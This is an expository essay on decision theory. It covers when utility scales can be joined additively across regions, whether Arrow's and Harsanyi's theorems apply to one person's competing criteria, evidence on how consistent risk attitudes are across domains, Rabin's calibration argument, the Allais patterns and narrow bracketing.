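1. Choose a starting box and fix the zeros and the unit of its scales.
2. Add a box that overlaps one already covered, and match their scales on that overlap. The new box may also share attribute levels with boxes far away, such as jobs with the same holiday but very different pay. To show that the two holiday scales agree, start where they already match and move along them. At each level, condition 2 provides a chain of overlapping boxes through jobs with exactly that much holiday. The two scales can therefore differ only in zero and unit near that level, and since they match just below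 it, they also match just above it.
3. Continue until no box remains. Condition 1 ensures that the process can't stop with part of the region uncovered.
4. Show that the resulting total ranks options correctly across boxes. Within each small box, options that the agent ranks equal have equal totals. Condition 3 lets us move through small boxes between any two such options, so their totals are equal everywhere. Moving upwards through better and better options, the total rises at every small step and never returns to its starting value.
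5. The local scales are continuous and leave no gaps where they join, so the global ones are continuous too. Since each extension was forced, only the choices in step 1 were free.

The job example fails only condition 3. The jobs with a total of −0.5 form an unbroken line, but those with a total of 0.2 form two separate lines, because the section between them would lie in the missing quarter. We therefore can't use step 4 to compare jobs on one line with jobs on the other.

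If condition 2 fails, an attribute may need two different scales. In an example from Wakker's 1993 paper, the region consists of three overlapping rectangles:

| Rectangle | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
| Middle | 2 to 5 | −3 to 0 |
| Right | 4 to 7 | −1 to 2 |

The agent's utility is x₁ + 2x₂ in the right rectangle when x₂ is above 0, and x₁ + x₂ everywhere else. Additive scales can fit the left and middle rectangles together, or the middle and right ones. No additive scales fit all three, because raising x₂ from 0 to 1 is worth one unit of x₁ on the left and two on the right. The options with x₂ = 1 lie in two separate pieces, so no chain of boxes at that level connects the two scales.

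If condition 1 fails, the scales may have no suitable zeros and units. Suppose someone prefers any house to any flat, and ranks homes of each type by size plus garden area, with no upper limit on either. Root and Sadler give an example with the same structure for games. Whatever zeros and units we choose, a large enough flat will score higher than a small house. We could compress the flats' scores to fit below the houses' scores, as we could with fruit and dairy, and still have a utility function, but the scores would no longer be sums.

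These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Someone who ranks all the available jobs by x₁ + x₂, without the exception, has an additive representation even though condition 3 fails. Regions that contain every combination of levels satisfy all three conditions. So do sets of options whose payoffs are listed from best to worst, which economists use in some alternatives to expected utility. But a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, can fail condition 3.

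Additive scores can also fail at boundary points. Suppose U = log x₁ + log x₂ wherever both amounts are positive. At the added option (0, 0), both scales go to minus infinity. The agent can still rank that option last, but no finite additive score fits it.

### Surveying one region at a time

Someone who surveys preferences region by region can therefore fit every region perfectly, with perfect agreement wherever regions overlap, and still predict choices between regions wrongly. The two researchers who studied jobs need to ask people to compare well-paid jobs directly with long-holiday jobs, especially jobs with equal positive totals, because more questions within each region wouldn't help. In the example with three rectangles, the researcher could find the problem by checking whether the scale for x₂ is the same in the left and right rectangles, without a direct comparison between them.

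Joined scales need the same kind of check when a further attribute, such as the city, divides the options into layers. Suppose a person values a job in Leeds at p + h and a job in York at (p + h)², where p and h are positive scores for pay and holiday. Within each city, the additive scale p + h ranks the jobs correctly. Jobs with a total of 1 tie across the cities, and so do jobs with totals close to 0, but a York job with a total of 0.5 is only as good as a Leeds job with a total of 0.25. Two ties are enough to set a zero and a unit, so at least a third is needed to test whether the scales match.

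Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations*, give a condition that rules out this mismatch. With two levels of pay and two of holiday, each city has four possible jobs. If three of the jobs in one city tie with the corresponding three in the other, the fourth pair must also tie. In the example, York jobs with totals of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 tie with Leeds jobs with totals of 0, 0.25 and 0.25, but the fourth jobs are worth 1 and 0.5. Qin and Rommeswinkel's own example of a violation, (f(x) + g(y))h(z), isn't one, because it multiplies out to f(x)h(z) + g(y)h(z), which already has the form they want, with one term for each attribute in each layer.

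## Can competing criteria within one person be combined like votes?

Fitting scales to pay and holiday works only if the person already has an overall ranking for the scales to match. People often have to form that ranking first, from comparisons that conflict. One way to study how they do this is to treat each criterion as a voter with its own coherent ranking, then apply social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, to a single person.

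### Three jobs and three criteria

Suppose someone has job offers from a bank, a laboratory and a school:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Bank | Laboratory | School |
| Interest | Laboratory | School | Bank |
| Location | School | Bank | Laboratory |

A person choosing among jobs at a bank, a laboratory and a school might compare them on pay, interest and location, and prefer whichever job is better on more criteria. They would then prefer the bank to the laboratory for its pay and location, the laboratory to the school for its pay and interest, and the school to the bank for its interest and location. The ranking on each criterion is coherent, but combining the three rankings this way produces a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

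In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) used this pattern to explain circular preferences. He showed 62 students pairs of hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and asked them to choose one from each pair. Seventeen students had circular preferences, always in the direction that a majority vote among the three criteria would produce. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, argues that such a cycle can be reasonable if the criteria matter about equally.

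It is less certain that people have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of people and animals and concluded that unambiguous evidence of such preferences was lacking. A student who answers each question only once may appear to have intransitive preferences because they changed their mind between questions.

### Arrow's theorem

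Counting criteria is only one possible rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could meet a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five, which become the following when criteria replace voters:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the criteria could give.
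- Ordering: the overall ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Unanimity: if every criterion ranks one job strictly above another, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two jobs depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is no criterion whose strict rankings always become the overall ranking, whatever the other criteria say.

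Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are at least three options and finitely many criteria.

One proof uses the cycle above. A group of criteria is decisive if the overall ranking follows the group whenever its members agree. By unanimity, all the criteria together are decisive. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. Suppose also that the first part ranks the bank over the laboratory over the school, the second ranks the laboratory over the school over the bank, and all other criteria rank the school over the bank over the laboratory. Both parts rank the laboratory above the school, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts the bank above the school, it agrees with the first part against every other criterion. If not, transitivity puts the laboratory above the bank, and the overall ranking agrees with the second part against every other criterion.

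If the first part prevails on one pair, the other conditions make it decisive on every pair. Suppose it ranked the bank above the school and prevailed. Now let it rank the bank first, the school second and the laboratory third, while the other criteria all put the school first. The bank still beats the school, and the school beats the laboratory by unanimity, so the bank must beat the laboratory however the other criteria rank those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. We can keep splitting the decisive part until it contains a single criterion, which is then a dictator.

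### Are the conditions reasonable inside one mind?

Susan Hurley, in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985), objected to the first condition. A voter might have ranked the candidates differently, but a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. If the bank pays £50,000 and the school £30,000, the school can't rank higher on pay. A rule for these particular jobs therefore doesn't need to handle other combinations of rankings, which Arrow's proof requires. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, defends the condition by arguing that a procedure should work for different people with different values.

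Versions of Arrow's theorem for a single set of rankings need a stronger condition, neutrality. If every criterion ranks A against B in the same way as it ranks C against D, the overall ranking must treat the two pairs alike. Suppose one job pays £20,000 more than the alternative but has a slightly longer commute, and another pays £20 more than its alternative, with the same increase in commute. The criteria rank both pairs in the same way, so neutrality requires the person to accept both jobs or refuse both. But someone could reasonably take the first and refuse the second.

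Another way to restrict the domain is to assume that the criteria have something in common. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters can't produce a majority cycle if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that all the options lie on one line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, discusses a proposal that engineering criteria have this form, because engineers usually want more of something, less of it or a particular target. He gives a counterexample with four designs:

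| Criterion | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Low weight | a, b, c, d |
| High power for its weight | c, b, d, a |
| Low cost | d, a, b, c |

Each criterion has a simple aim, but a beats b, b beats d and d beats a.

The ban on dictators loses much of its appeal inside one person, because ignoring a criterion doesn't wrong anyone the way ignoring a voter does. But letting one criterion dictate can still lead to bad choices. Someone who chooses jobs by pay, and considers how interesting they are only to break ties, would take a job that paid one pound more however dull it was. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) treats the criteria for judging scientific theories as voters and considers letting fit with the data be the dictator. He rejects this because data contain random errors, so the theory that fits them best need not be the best theory.

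Giving up the ordering condition would allow the cycle, but then the person's choice could depend on the order in which they compare the jobs. If they start with the bank and the laboratory, they keep the bank and then choose the school over it. If they start with the laboratory and the school, they keep the laboratory and then choose the bank. A milder change requires only strict preference to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule meeting the other conditions then has a group of criteria that determines the person's preference when they all agree, and each criterion in the group can block a strict preference opposite to its own. If all three criteria belong to this group, the person is indifferent between any two of the jobs.

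### The Borda count

The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, does not satisfy independence. With three jobs, each criterion gives 2 points to its first-ranked job, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, and the overall ranking follows the totals. In the example, every job gets 3 points, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. The least-squares method for networks of comparisons gives the same result, and it always produces the Borda ranking when a job's margin over another is the number of criteria that favour it minus the number that don't.

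Now suppose the school job turns out to be duller than the bank job, so the ranking by interest becomes laboratory, bank, school. The bank now has 4 points and the laboratory 3, so the bank ranks higher, although neither job has changed. The Borda count uses the number of options between two jobs as a stand-in for how far apart they are, and that number depends on which other jobs are on the list.

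Some arguments for independence are weaker for criteria than for voters. Voters can exploit the Borda count by insincerely ranking a rival last, and Borda is said to have replied that he intended his scheme for honest people. This problem doesn't arise with criteria such as salary and commuting time, although a person can deceive themselves about how interesting a job is. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls independence an unfortunate idea even for voters and traces it to the positivist view that only observable choices give preferences meaning.

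### Comparable strengths

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show whether the bank pays a little more than the laboratory or a lot more. Suppose the person scores each job out of 10:

| Job | Pay | Interest | Location | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Laboratory | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| School | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 | 4 |

The three rankings are the same as before, but the laboratory now has the highest total. Adding scores makes sense only if a point of pay is worth as much as a point of interest. If we double all the pay scores, the relative gaps in pay between the jobs stay the same, but the totals become 26, 24 and 20, which puts the bank first.

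Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that escaping Arrow's theorem requires comparing strength of preference across criteria, not just measuring it within each one. For voters, this means finding out whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. A single person can at least ask themselves how much pay they would give up for a more interesting job.

Criteria can be comparable without sharing a unit. Grades are enough if "good" means the same for pay as for location, because ranking the jobs by their middle grade then meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Okasha also points out that comparing percentage changes can be enough when every scale has a natural zero and no negative values. The person can then multiply each job's scores, which gives 108, 162 and 140. Doubling the pay scores doubles all three products, so their order stays the same.

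Criteria are also harder to combine when they are measured on different types of scale. For example, someone may know each job's pay in pounds but only be able to rank the jobs by how interesting they are. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that seemingly plausible conditions on combining such scales cannot all be satisfied together.

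Even when scores are fully comparable, there are many rules for combining them. Adding up the scores puts the laboratory first, adding them with double weight on pay puts the bank first, and ranking jobs by their lowest score puts the school first. All three rules satisfy Arrow's conditions as adapted to scores. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem leads to a problem that the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn had described, where many rules are acceptable and there is no neutral way to choose between them.

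### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi narrowed the choice in 1955 by considering gambles. His theorem makes three assumptions, stated here for criteria:

1. Each criterion i ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function, uᵢ.
2. The person as a whole ranks gambles by the expected value of an overall utility function, U.
3. If every criterion ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the person.

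It follows that

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where c is a constant and none of the weights wᵢ is negative.

We can see why by treating the scores in the table as utilities and plotting each job as a point. The bank is at (9, 2, 6) and the laboratory at (6, 9, 3). A fair coin toss between them is at the midpoint, (7.5, 5.5, 4.5). The third assumption requires two gambles at the same point to have the same overall utility, so U depends only on the point. The second requires U at the midpoint to be the average of its values for the two jobs, and at other odds to be the average weighted by those odds. A function that averages this way between any two points is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. No weight can be negative, because the person could then prefer a gamble that no criterion favours, which the third assumption forbids.

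Harsanyi's theorem rules out ranking by the lowest score. The coin toss has a lowest expected score of 4.5, so that rule ranks it above both the bank and the laboratory, but expected utility never ranks a toss above both of its prizes. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a toss between two people can be better than favouring one of them, because it is fairer. This objection is weak for pay and location, since neither can be treated unfairly.

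Unanimity, Harsanyi's third assumption, is easier to question. The test for additive utility compares two coin tosses, one between the best job and the worst, the other between a job with only good pay and a job with only long holidays. Both tosses give an even chance of the best or worst level on each criterion, so they are equally good on each criterion taken alone. Unanimity therefore requires the person to be indifferent between them. But someone who dreads a job that is bad in both respects will prefer the second toss, and that preference could be sensible.

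The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. A person who weights the three criteria equally ranks the laboratory first, and one who gives pay double weight ranks the bank first, though both satisfy all three assumptions. If someone's preferences are settled, trade-off questions can reveal the weights, unless two criteria always rise and fall together. Someone still deciding how much pay should matter learns from the theorem only that some set of weights will represent their preferences.

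### Conflicting beliefs

The probabilities in Harsanyi's gambles are known. When a person also has to judge the probabilities, they may have conflicting beliefs as well as conflicting values. Suppose someone is thinking of joining a start-up. If it thrives, they will have money and long hours, and if it folds, they will have severance pay and free time. Both their estimate of its chances and what they care about vary with their mood. Staying in their present job has a utility of 0.

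| Mood | Chance of thriving | Utility if it thrives | Utility if it folds | Expected utility of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 80% | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Tired | 20% | −3 | 2 | 1 |

They favour joining in both moods. But if they add the two utilities with equal weights, joining has a utility of −1 whether the start-up thrives or folds, so they should stay whatever its chances. If they settle on a 50% chance that it thrives, joining has an expected utility of −0.5 in each mood, so they favour staying in both. Their original agreement on joining depends on incompatible beliefs. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

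Mongin proved in 1995 that the conflict is general. If the parts' beliefs and utilities both differ enough, the whole person can follow expected utility and respect unanimity only by adopting the beliefs and utilities of a single part. Under a stricter form of unanimity, even that is impossible. This is because unanimity requires a weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities, in which each part's probabilities multiply only its own utilities. If the person instead averages the parts' probabilities and averages their utilities, the ambitious mood's probabilities also multiply the tired mood's utilities, and vice versa.

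One solution is to respect unanimity only when the parts agree about the relevant probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that the overall utility can then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, and the overall probability a weighted average of their probabilities. This seems natural for one person, who has the same evidence in both moods and can settle on a probability before asking what they want.

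### Are motives enough like voters?

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questions the common assumption that an individual's choices reflect a single set of values. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause had applied Arrow's theorem to the individual in 1986, in a chapter named after Goethe's Faust, who laments that two souls live in his breast. If they are right, the claim that a person has one ranking needs an argument, just as it does for a society.

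One such argument is stronger when applied to a person than to a society. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow expected society to be rational as if it were a single agent. Levi (1982) considers the reply that groups are sometimes agents too. A person is clearly an agent, and can accept only one of the three jobs. But making one choice doesn't require a complete ranking of the options.

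Criteria are also harder to count than voters. Suppose the person splits location into commute and neighbourhood, and the jobs rank the same on both as they did on location. The school now beats the bank by three criteria to one and ties with the laboratory, so no job beats it. The result has changed only because the person described the same jobs differently. Weights can correct for such double counting, but only if the person already knows how much each criterion matters.

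Motives can also change on reflection. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe Liza, who puts down a murder mystery to write an essay. She might enjoy writing more, or she might prefer reading but have a deadline or not want to let her co-author down. Each of these reasons rests on further reasons, and if she examines them, she may find that the conflict disappears. Arrow's framework takes the rankings as given, so it doesn't account for this kind of change.

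A motive may also leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose a person prefers apples to pears and yogurt to cheese for taste, but pears to yogurt and cheese to apples for health, and neither motive ranks any other pair. If the person follows whichever motive ranks a pair, they get the four-food cycle. Binder proves that with two or more motives and at least four options, no rule can always avoid cycles if it follows a motive whenever that motive alone ranks a pair.

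Her remedy is to require that if one motive ranks A over B and another ranks B over C, some motive must rank A over C. The person can then safely prefer one option to another whenever at least one motive ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Taste and health fail this requirement, because neither ranks apples over yogurt. Pay, interest and location meet it, but they conflict on every pair of jobs, so the rule leaves the bank, the laboratory and the school unranked.

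## Do people's risk attitudes in different areas of life fit one utility function?

Many economic models give each person one utility function over wealth and apply it to every risky choice, from health insurance to pensions. If the function is concave, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk-averse and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. The more sharply the function curves, the more the person will pay to avoid a given risk. Someone's choice of health insurance should then help predict how they invest, because both choices depend on the same curve.

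### Six choices by the same employees

Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, studied 12,752 American employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa. The company introduced new benefits in 2004, so employees had to make many of their choices again. They chose how much health, prescription drug, dental, and short- and long-term disability insurance to take. They also chose investments for their 401(k), an American retirement account, and the researchers recorded the share of contributions that went into the two safest funds. Within each area, the options differed mainly in how much financial risk the employee kept, so the researchers could rank them from riskiest to safest.

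Employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one area tended to do so in the others, but the strength of this relationship varied widely:

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and retirement investments | 0.06 |

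The average correlation across all 15 pairs was 0.19. Employees who expect large medical bills might buy several kinds of generous insurance without being unusually risk-averse, but most of the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers adjusted for predicted and actual claims.

The correlations average only 0.19, but they would be well below 1 even if each employee had a single utility function. Suppose ten people with stable risk attitudes can buy two kinds of insurance, one cheap and one expensive. If only the least risk-averse person refuses the cheap one and only the most risk-averse person buys the expensive one, the correlation between the two choices is 0.11.

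A better benchmark is the correlation between the same employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the menu changed. It was 0.20, about the same as the average correlation between different areas in 2004. Employees' other five choices explained 23% of the variation in their health insurance choices, compared with 4% for demographic details such as age, sex and pay. For retirement investments, the insurance choices explained 0.4% and demographic details explained 4%.

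### Ranking people and fitting a person

Correlations show whether the same people are cautious in different areas, but not whether each person has one utility function. If everyone were ten times as risk-averse about their home as about their car, people would rank in the same order of caution in both areas, but nobody's choices would fit a single function.

Einav and colleagues therefore calculated the range of risk aversion that could explain each choice, and checked whether an employee's six ranges overlapped. They assumed that employees expected the same spread of costs as similar coworkers. Only 5.3% of employees passed this test according to the paper's text, or 8% according to its table. The researchers then allowed employees to overweight or underweight costs by a factor that could differ between areas but was the same for everyone. With the factors that made the most employees consistent,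 the share rose to about 30%. Adjusting only the factor for retirement investments was enough to raise it to 28%, so most of the conflict was between that area and the others.

Some of these employees passed automatically because they took the safest option in every area, and high enough risk aversion explains all of those choices. Only 5% of employees did this in all six areas, but 26% did so in the five insurance areas, where at most 38% passed. About two thirds of the apparent consistency in insurance therefore came from people who always chose the safest option. Failing the test doesn't prove that someone's risk attitudes are inconsistent either, since an employee who knows they need expensive dental work may buy generous dental insurance without being especially risk-averse about their teeth.

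Home and car insurance allow a closer comparison because customers choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, for each. Assuming that households knew how likely they were to make a claim and maximized expected utility, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, rejected the hypothesis that households had the same risk aversion in both areas. Many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

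Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, tested only whether the ranking of households by risk aversion was stable, and included liability insurance as well. The ranking was stable across areas with similar stakes but not across areas with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this difference.

Households may also choose inconsistently because they overlook some options. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) fits a model in which households differ in risk aversion and each considers only some of the available deductibles. The model closely matched choices across two kinds of car insurance and one kind of home insurance. A cautious household might have a $1,000 deductible on its car because it never looked at the $250 one. But a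 model with unobserved gaps in attention can fit many patterns of choice, so its good fit is only weak evidence that risk attitudes are stable.

### What people say about risk

Psychologists often measure risk attitudes with the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale, or DOSPERT, in which people rate how likely they would be to do various risky things. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues gave 304 people a version with 40 questions about investing, gambling, health and safety, ethics, social life and recreation. A model with a general willingness to take risks fitted the answers much better than one with six unrelated tendencies. This is weak evidence for a single risk attitude, because any broad correlation between the areas would have favoured the first model.

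The participants also made 120 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, one of which counted for real money. The general factor predicted these choices slightly better than the investing factor did, but both were weak predictors, with standardized coefficients of 0.17 and 0.12 in absolute value. Reeck and colleagues suggest that people have a fairly stable attitude to the risks they perceive but perceive different amounts of risk in different areas. An experienced skydiver, for example, may consider skydiving safe and still be cautious with their savings.

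*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between self-ratings of willingness to take risks and 0.20 between behavioural measures, such as choices between gambles. It was about 0.1 or less between different types of measure.

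Random error explains some of these low correlations. The behavioural measures had an average reliability of 0.25, meaning that random error made up three quarters of the variation between people. Two such measures can't be expected to correlate above 0.25, so a correlation of 0.20 is close to the maximum. But the self-ratings had a reliability of 0.61, which would allow a correlation of about 0.39 with the behavioural measures. The observed correlation is much lower, so self-ratings and choices between gambles probably measure different things.

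### From $100 to any sum

An expected-utility maximizer judges each outcome by the total wealth it would leave them with, so the same utility curve determines their choices about small and large gambles. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) that this is a severe restriction. He considers someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth. If this person maximizes expected utility with an increasing, concave function, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

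Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, give a short proof, which runs as follows for these amounts:

1. If the person refuses the gamble at wealth w, gaining $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. That is, u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).
2. Because u is concave, the last $100 below w are worth at most 100/110 as much as the last $110 below w. Combined with step 1, this means that each $110 block of wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block just below it.
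3. Let the first block above the person's current wealth be worth 1. However much they win, their winnings are worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11.
4. Going down from their current wealth, the blocks are worth at least 1.1, then 1.1², and so on. Eight blocks are worth at least 12.6 in total.
5. Losing eight blocks, or $880, therefore takes away more utility than winning any sum could add. Losing $1,000 is even worse.

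If one utility function fits all of a person's choices, even slight aversion to small risks implies extreme aversion to large ones. Someone who refuses, at every level of wealth, to risk $100 for an even chance of gaining $101 must also refuse to risk $8,000 for an even chance of gaining any sum.

The argument largely holds even if, as one reply goes, nobody would refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth. Suppose a person with $290,000 would refuse it at any wealth up to $300,000, and assume only that their utility function stays concave above that. Balter and colleagues calculate that this person must still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2.4 million.

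Rabin's preferred explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losses than about equal gains relative to one's current position. Someone who counts losses twice as much as gains turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because −200 + 110 is negative, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,500. Loss aversion avoids the absurd conclusion by giving up the single utility function of wealth. The person measures gains and losses from their current wealth, so they value the same final wealth differently depending on where they started.

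One could also keep expected utility and treat the refusal of small gambles as a mistake. Rabin accepts that diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's aversion to very large risks. But it implies that for gambles of $100, people should care almost only about the average payoff. Anyone who wants to follow the theory would have to accept many small gambles they now refuse. Replacing expected utility with another theory of final wealth may not avoid the problem, because Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal extended Rabin's argument to a broader class of preferences in 2008.

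### The Allais patterns

People's choices can conflict with expected utility even when the prizes stay the same and only the probabilities change. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed two kinds of example. His common-consequence problem has two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

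Many people choose the certain million but then prefer the 10% chance of $5 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing the certain million means that 0.11u($1 million) is greater than 0.10u($5 million). Choosing the 10% chance means the reverse, so no utility function over money makes both choices maximize expected utility.

In a common-ratio problem, the experimenter multiplies all the chances of winning by the same number. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's version offers a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility theory predicts the same preference in both choices, because dividing all the winning probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four. But people tend to choose the safer option more often when it is certain.

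In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the 224 earlier experiments used numbers close to the original examples and that researchers almost always studied the two patterns separately. The percentages of people choosing each option can also mislead, because reducing the chances of winning brings the options closer together in utility. Careless mistakes may then become more common and change the percentages even if nobody's underlying preference changes.

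McGranaghan and colleagues tested both patterns together with three linked choices, such as these:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $27 for certain | 90% chance of $35 |
| Mixed | $27 for certain | 90% chance of $27 and 9% chance of $35 |
| Scaled-down | 10% chance of $27 | 9% chance of $35 |

Comparing the full and scaled-down choices tests for the common-ratio pattern, and comparing the mixed and scaled-down choices tests for the common-consequence pattern. The riskier option in the mixed choice gives a 90% chance of the safer full option and a 10% chance of the riskier full option, so comparing the full and mixed choices shows how people feel about mixtures of the two full options.

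The researchers recruited 2,102 people online and tested 20 combinations of probabilities. To reduce careless choices, they asked participants how large the riskier prize would have to be to make the two options equally good. For numbers close to the original examples, they found both of Allais's patterns. But over much of the range, participants were most willing to take a risk in the mixed choice, less willing in the scaled-down choice and least willing in the full choice. This is a modest common-ratio pattern combined with a reversed common-consequence pattern. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility that the researchers considered predicts this combination.

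The most common of 27 possible combinations accounted for only 15% of observations. The researchers estimate that about half of the variation in participants' answers came from real differences in preferences. The results are therefore strong evidence against expected utility as a description of the average participant, but they don't support a single alternative formula for everyone.

### Local utility functions for gambles

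In 1982 the economist Mark Machina showed that much of expected utility theory still holds without the independence axiom. Suppose a person ranks all gambles by a function V that changes smoothly with their probabilities. Near any given gamble, V is approximately linear in the probabilities, as expected utility is. The person therefore ranks small changes to that gamble approximately by expected utility, but the utility function may differ from one gamble to another.

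A simple formula can reproduce Allais's common-consequence pattern this way. Let P₁ and P₅ be the chances of winning $1 million and $5 million, let W = P₁ + P₅ be the chance of winning anything, and let

V = P₁ + 1.15P₅ + W²/2.

This person makes both of the usual choices. They value the certain million at 1.5 and the alternative at 1.495, and they value the 10% chance of $5 million at 0.12 and the 11% chance of $1 million at 0.116.

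Adding a small amount to P₁ raises V by about 1 + W times that amount, and adding it to P₅ raises V by about 1.15 + W times that amount. Near a gamble with a chance W of winning, the local utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are therefore 0, 1 + W and 1.15 + W. If we rescale utilities so that $5 million always has a utility of 1, expected utility recommends the safer option in both of Allais's choices when the utility of $1 million is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and the riskier option in both when it is below. The person's local utility of $1 million is 0.93 near the certain million, which is above this threshold, but 0.88 near the 11% chance, which is below it.

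We can still infer facts about all the person's preferences from the local functions. If every local function is increasing, the person always prefers a gamble that improves the chances of getting more money. If every local function is concave, they always dislike a wider spread of outcomes with the same average. Machina also proposed that local utility functions become more risk-averse as gambles get better, which would produce both of Allais's patterns.

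These preferences contain no cycles, because V gives every gamble a number. The local utility functions are all derived from V, which is a single utility function over gambles. But no single function over sums of money ranks all the gambles by expected utility. An adviser who measured this person's utility near the certain million would get 0.93 for $1 million and wrongly predict that they prefer the 11% chance of $1 million to the 10% chance of $5 million.

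The formula above also implies that people dislike mixtures of equally good gambles with different chances of winning, because W² curves upwards. McGranaghan and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment. They propose instead that people weigh the chance of winning anything against how much they value the possible winnings. Their formula is also quadratic in the probabilities, so Machina's method still applies. The method can fail if preferences jump, for instance if a guaranteed prize loses much of its appeal when there is even the slightest chance of not getting it.

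### Deciding one risk at a time

A person can use a utility function over total wealth to make the right choice only if they consider all their risks together. Narrow bracketing means deciding about each risk as if it were the only one. Rabin discusses a colleague of Paul Samuelson who refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but was willing to take 100 such gambles together. The 100 gambles yield $5,000 on average, with only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. But someone who received one offer a day and considered each separately might refuse all 100.

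Narrow bracketing can also lead people to choose a combination that is worse whatever they want the money for. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices, which they would face together:

- A: gain $240 for certain, or B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- C: lose $750 for certain, or D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people chose A and D, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give the same chances of gaining $250 and losing $750. That is $10 better in either case, so anyone who prefers more money should choose B and C. Everyone chose that combination when the researchers described the two combinations directly.

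Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated this experiment with real money and reported in 2009 that 28% of participants chose the worse combination. Larger shares of respondents did so in a survey of Americans that used larger, hypothetical sums. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly. Andrew Ellis and David Freeman later tested narrow bracketing in investing, sharing money with others and shopping. They classified about three quarters of participants as narrow bracketers and 13% as considering their choices together.

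Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that a person who brackets narrowly will choose a dominated combination in some pair of choices unless they have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that their attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. A utility function such as u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a measures risk aversion, has this property. For independent gambles X and Y, the expected utility of taking both is −E[e^(−aX)] × E[e^(−aY)], where E means the average. The best X is the one with the smallest E[e^(−aX)], whatever Y is, so this person loses nothing by deciding about each gamble separately.

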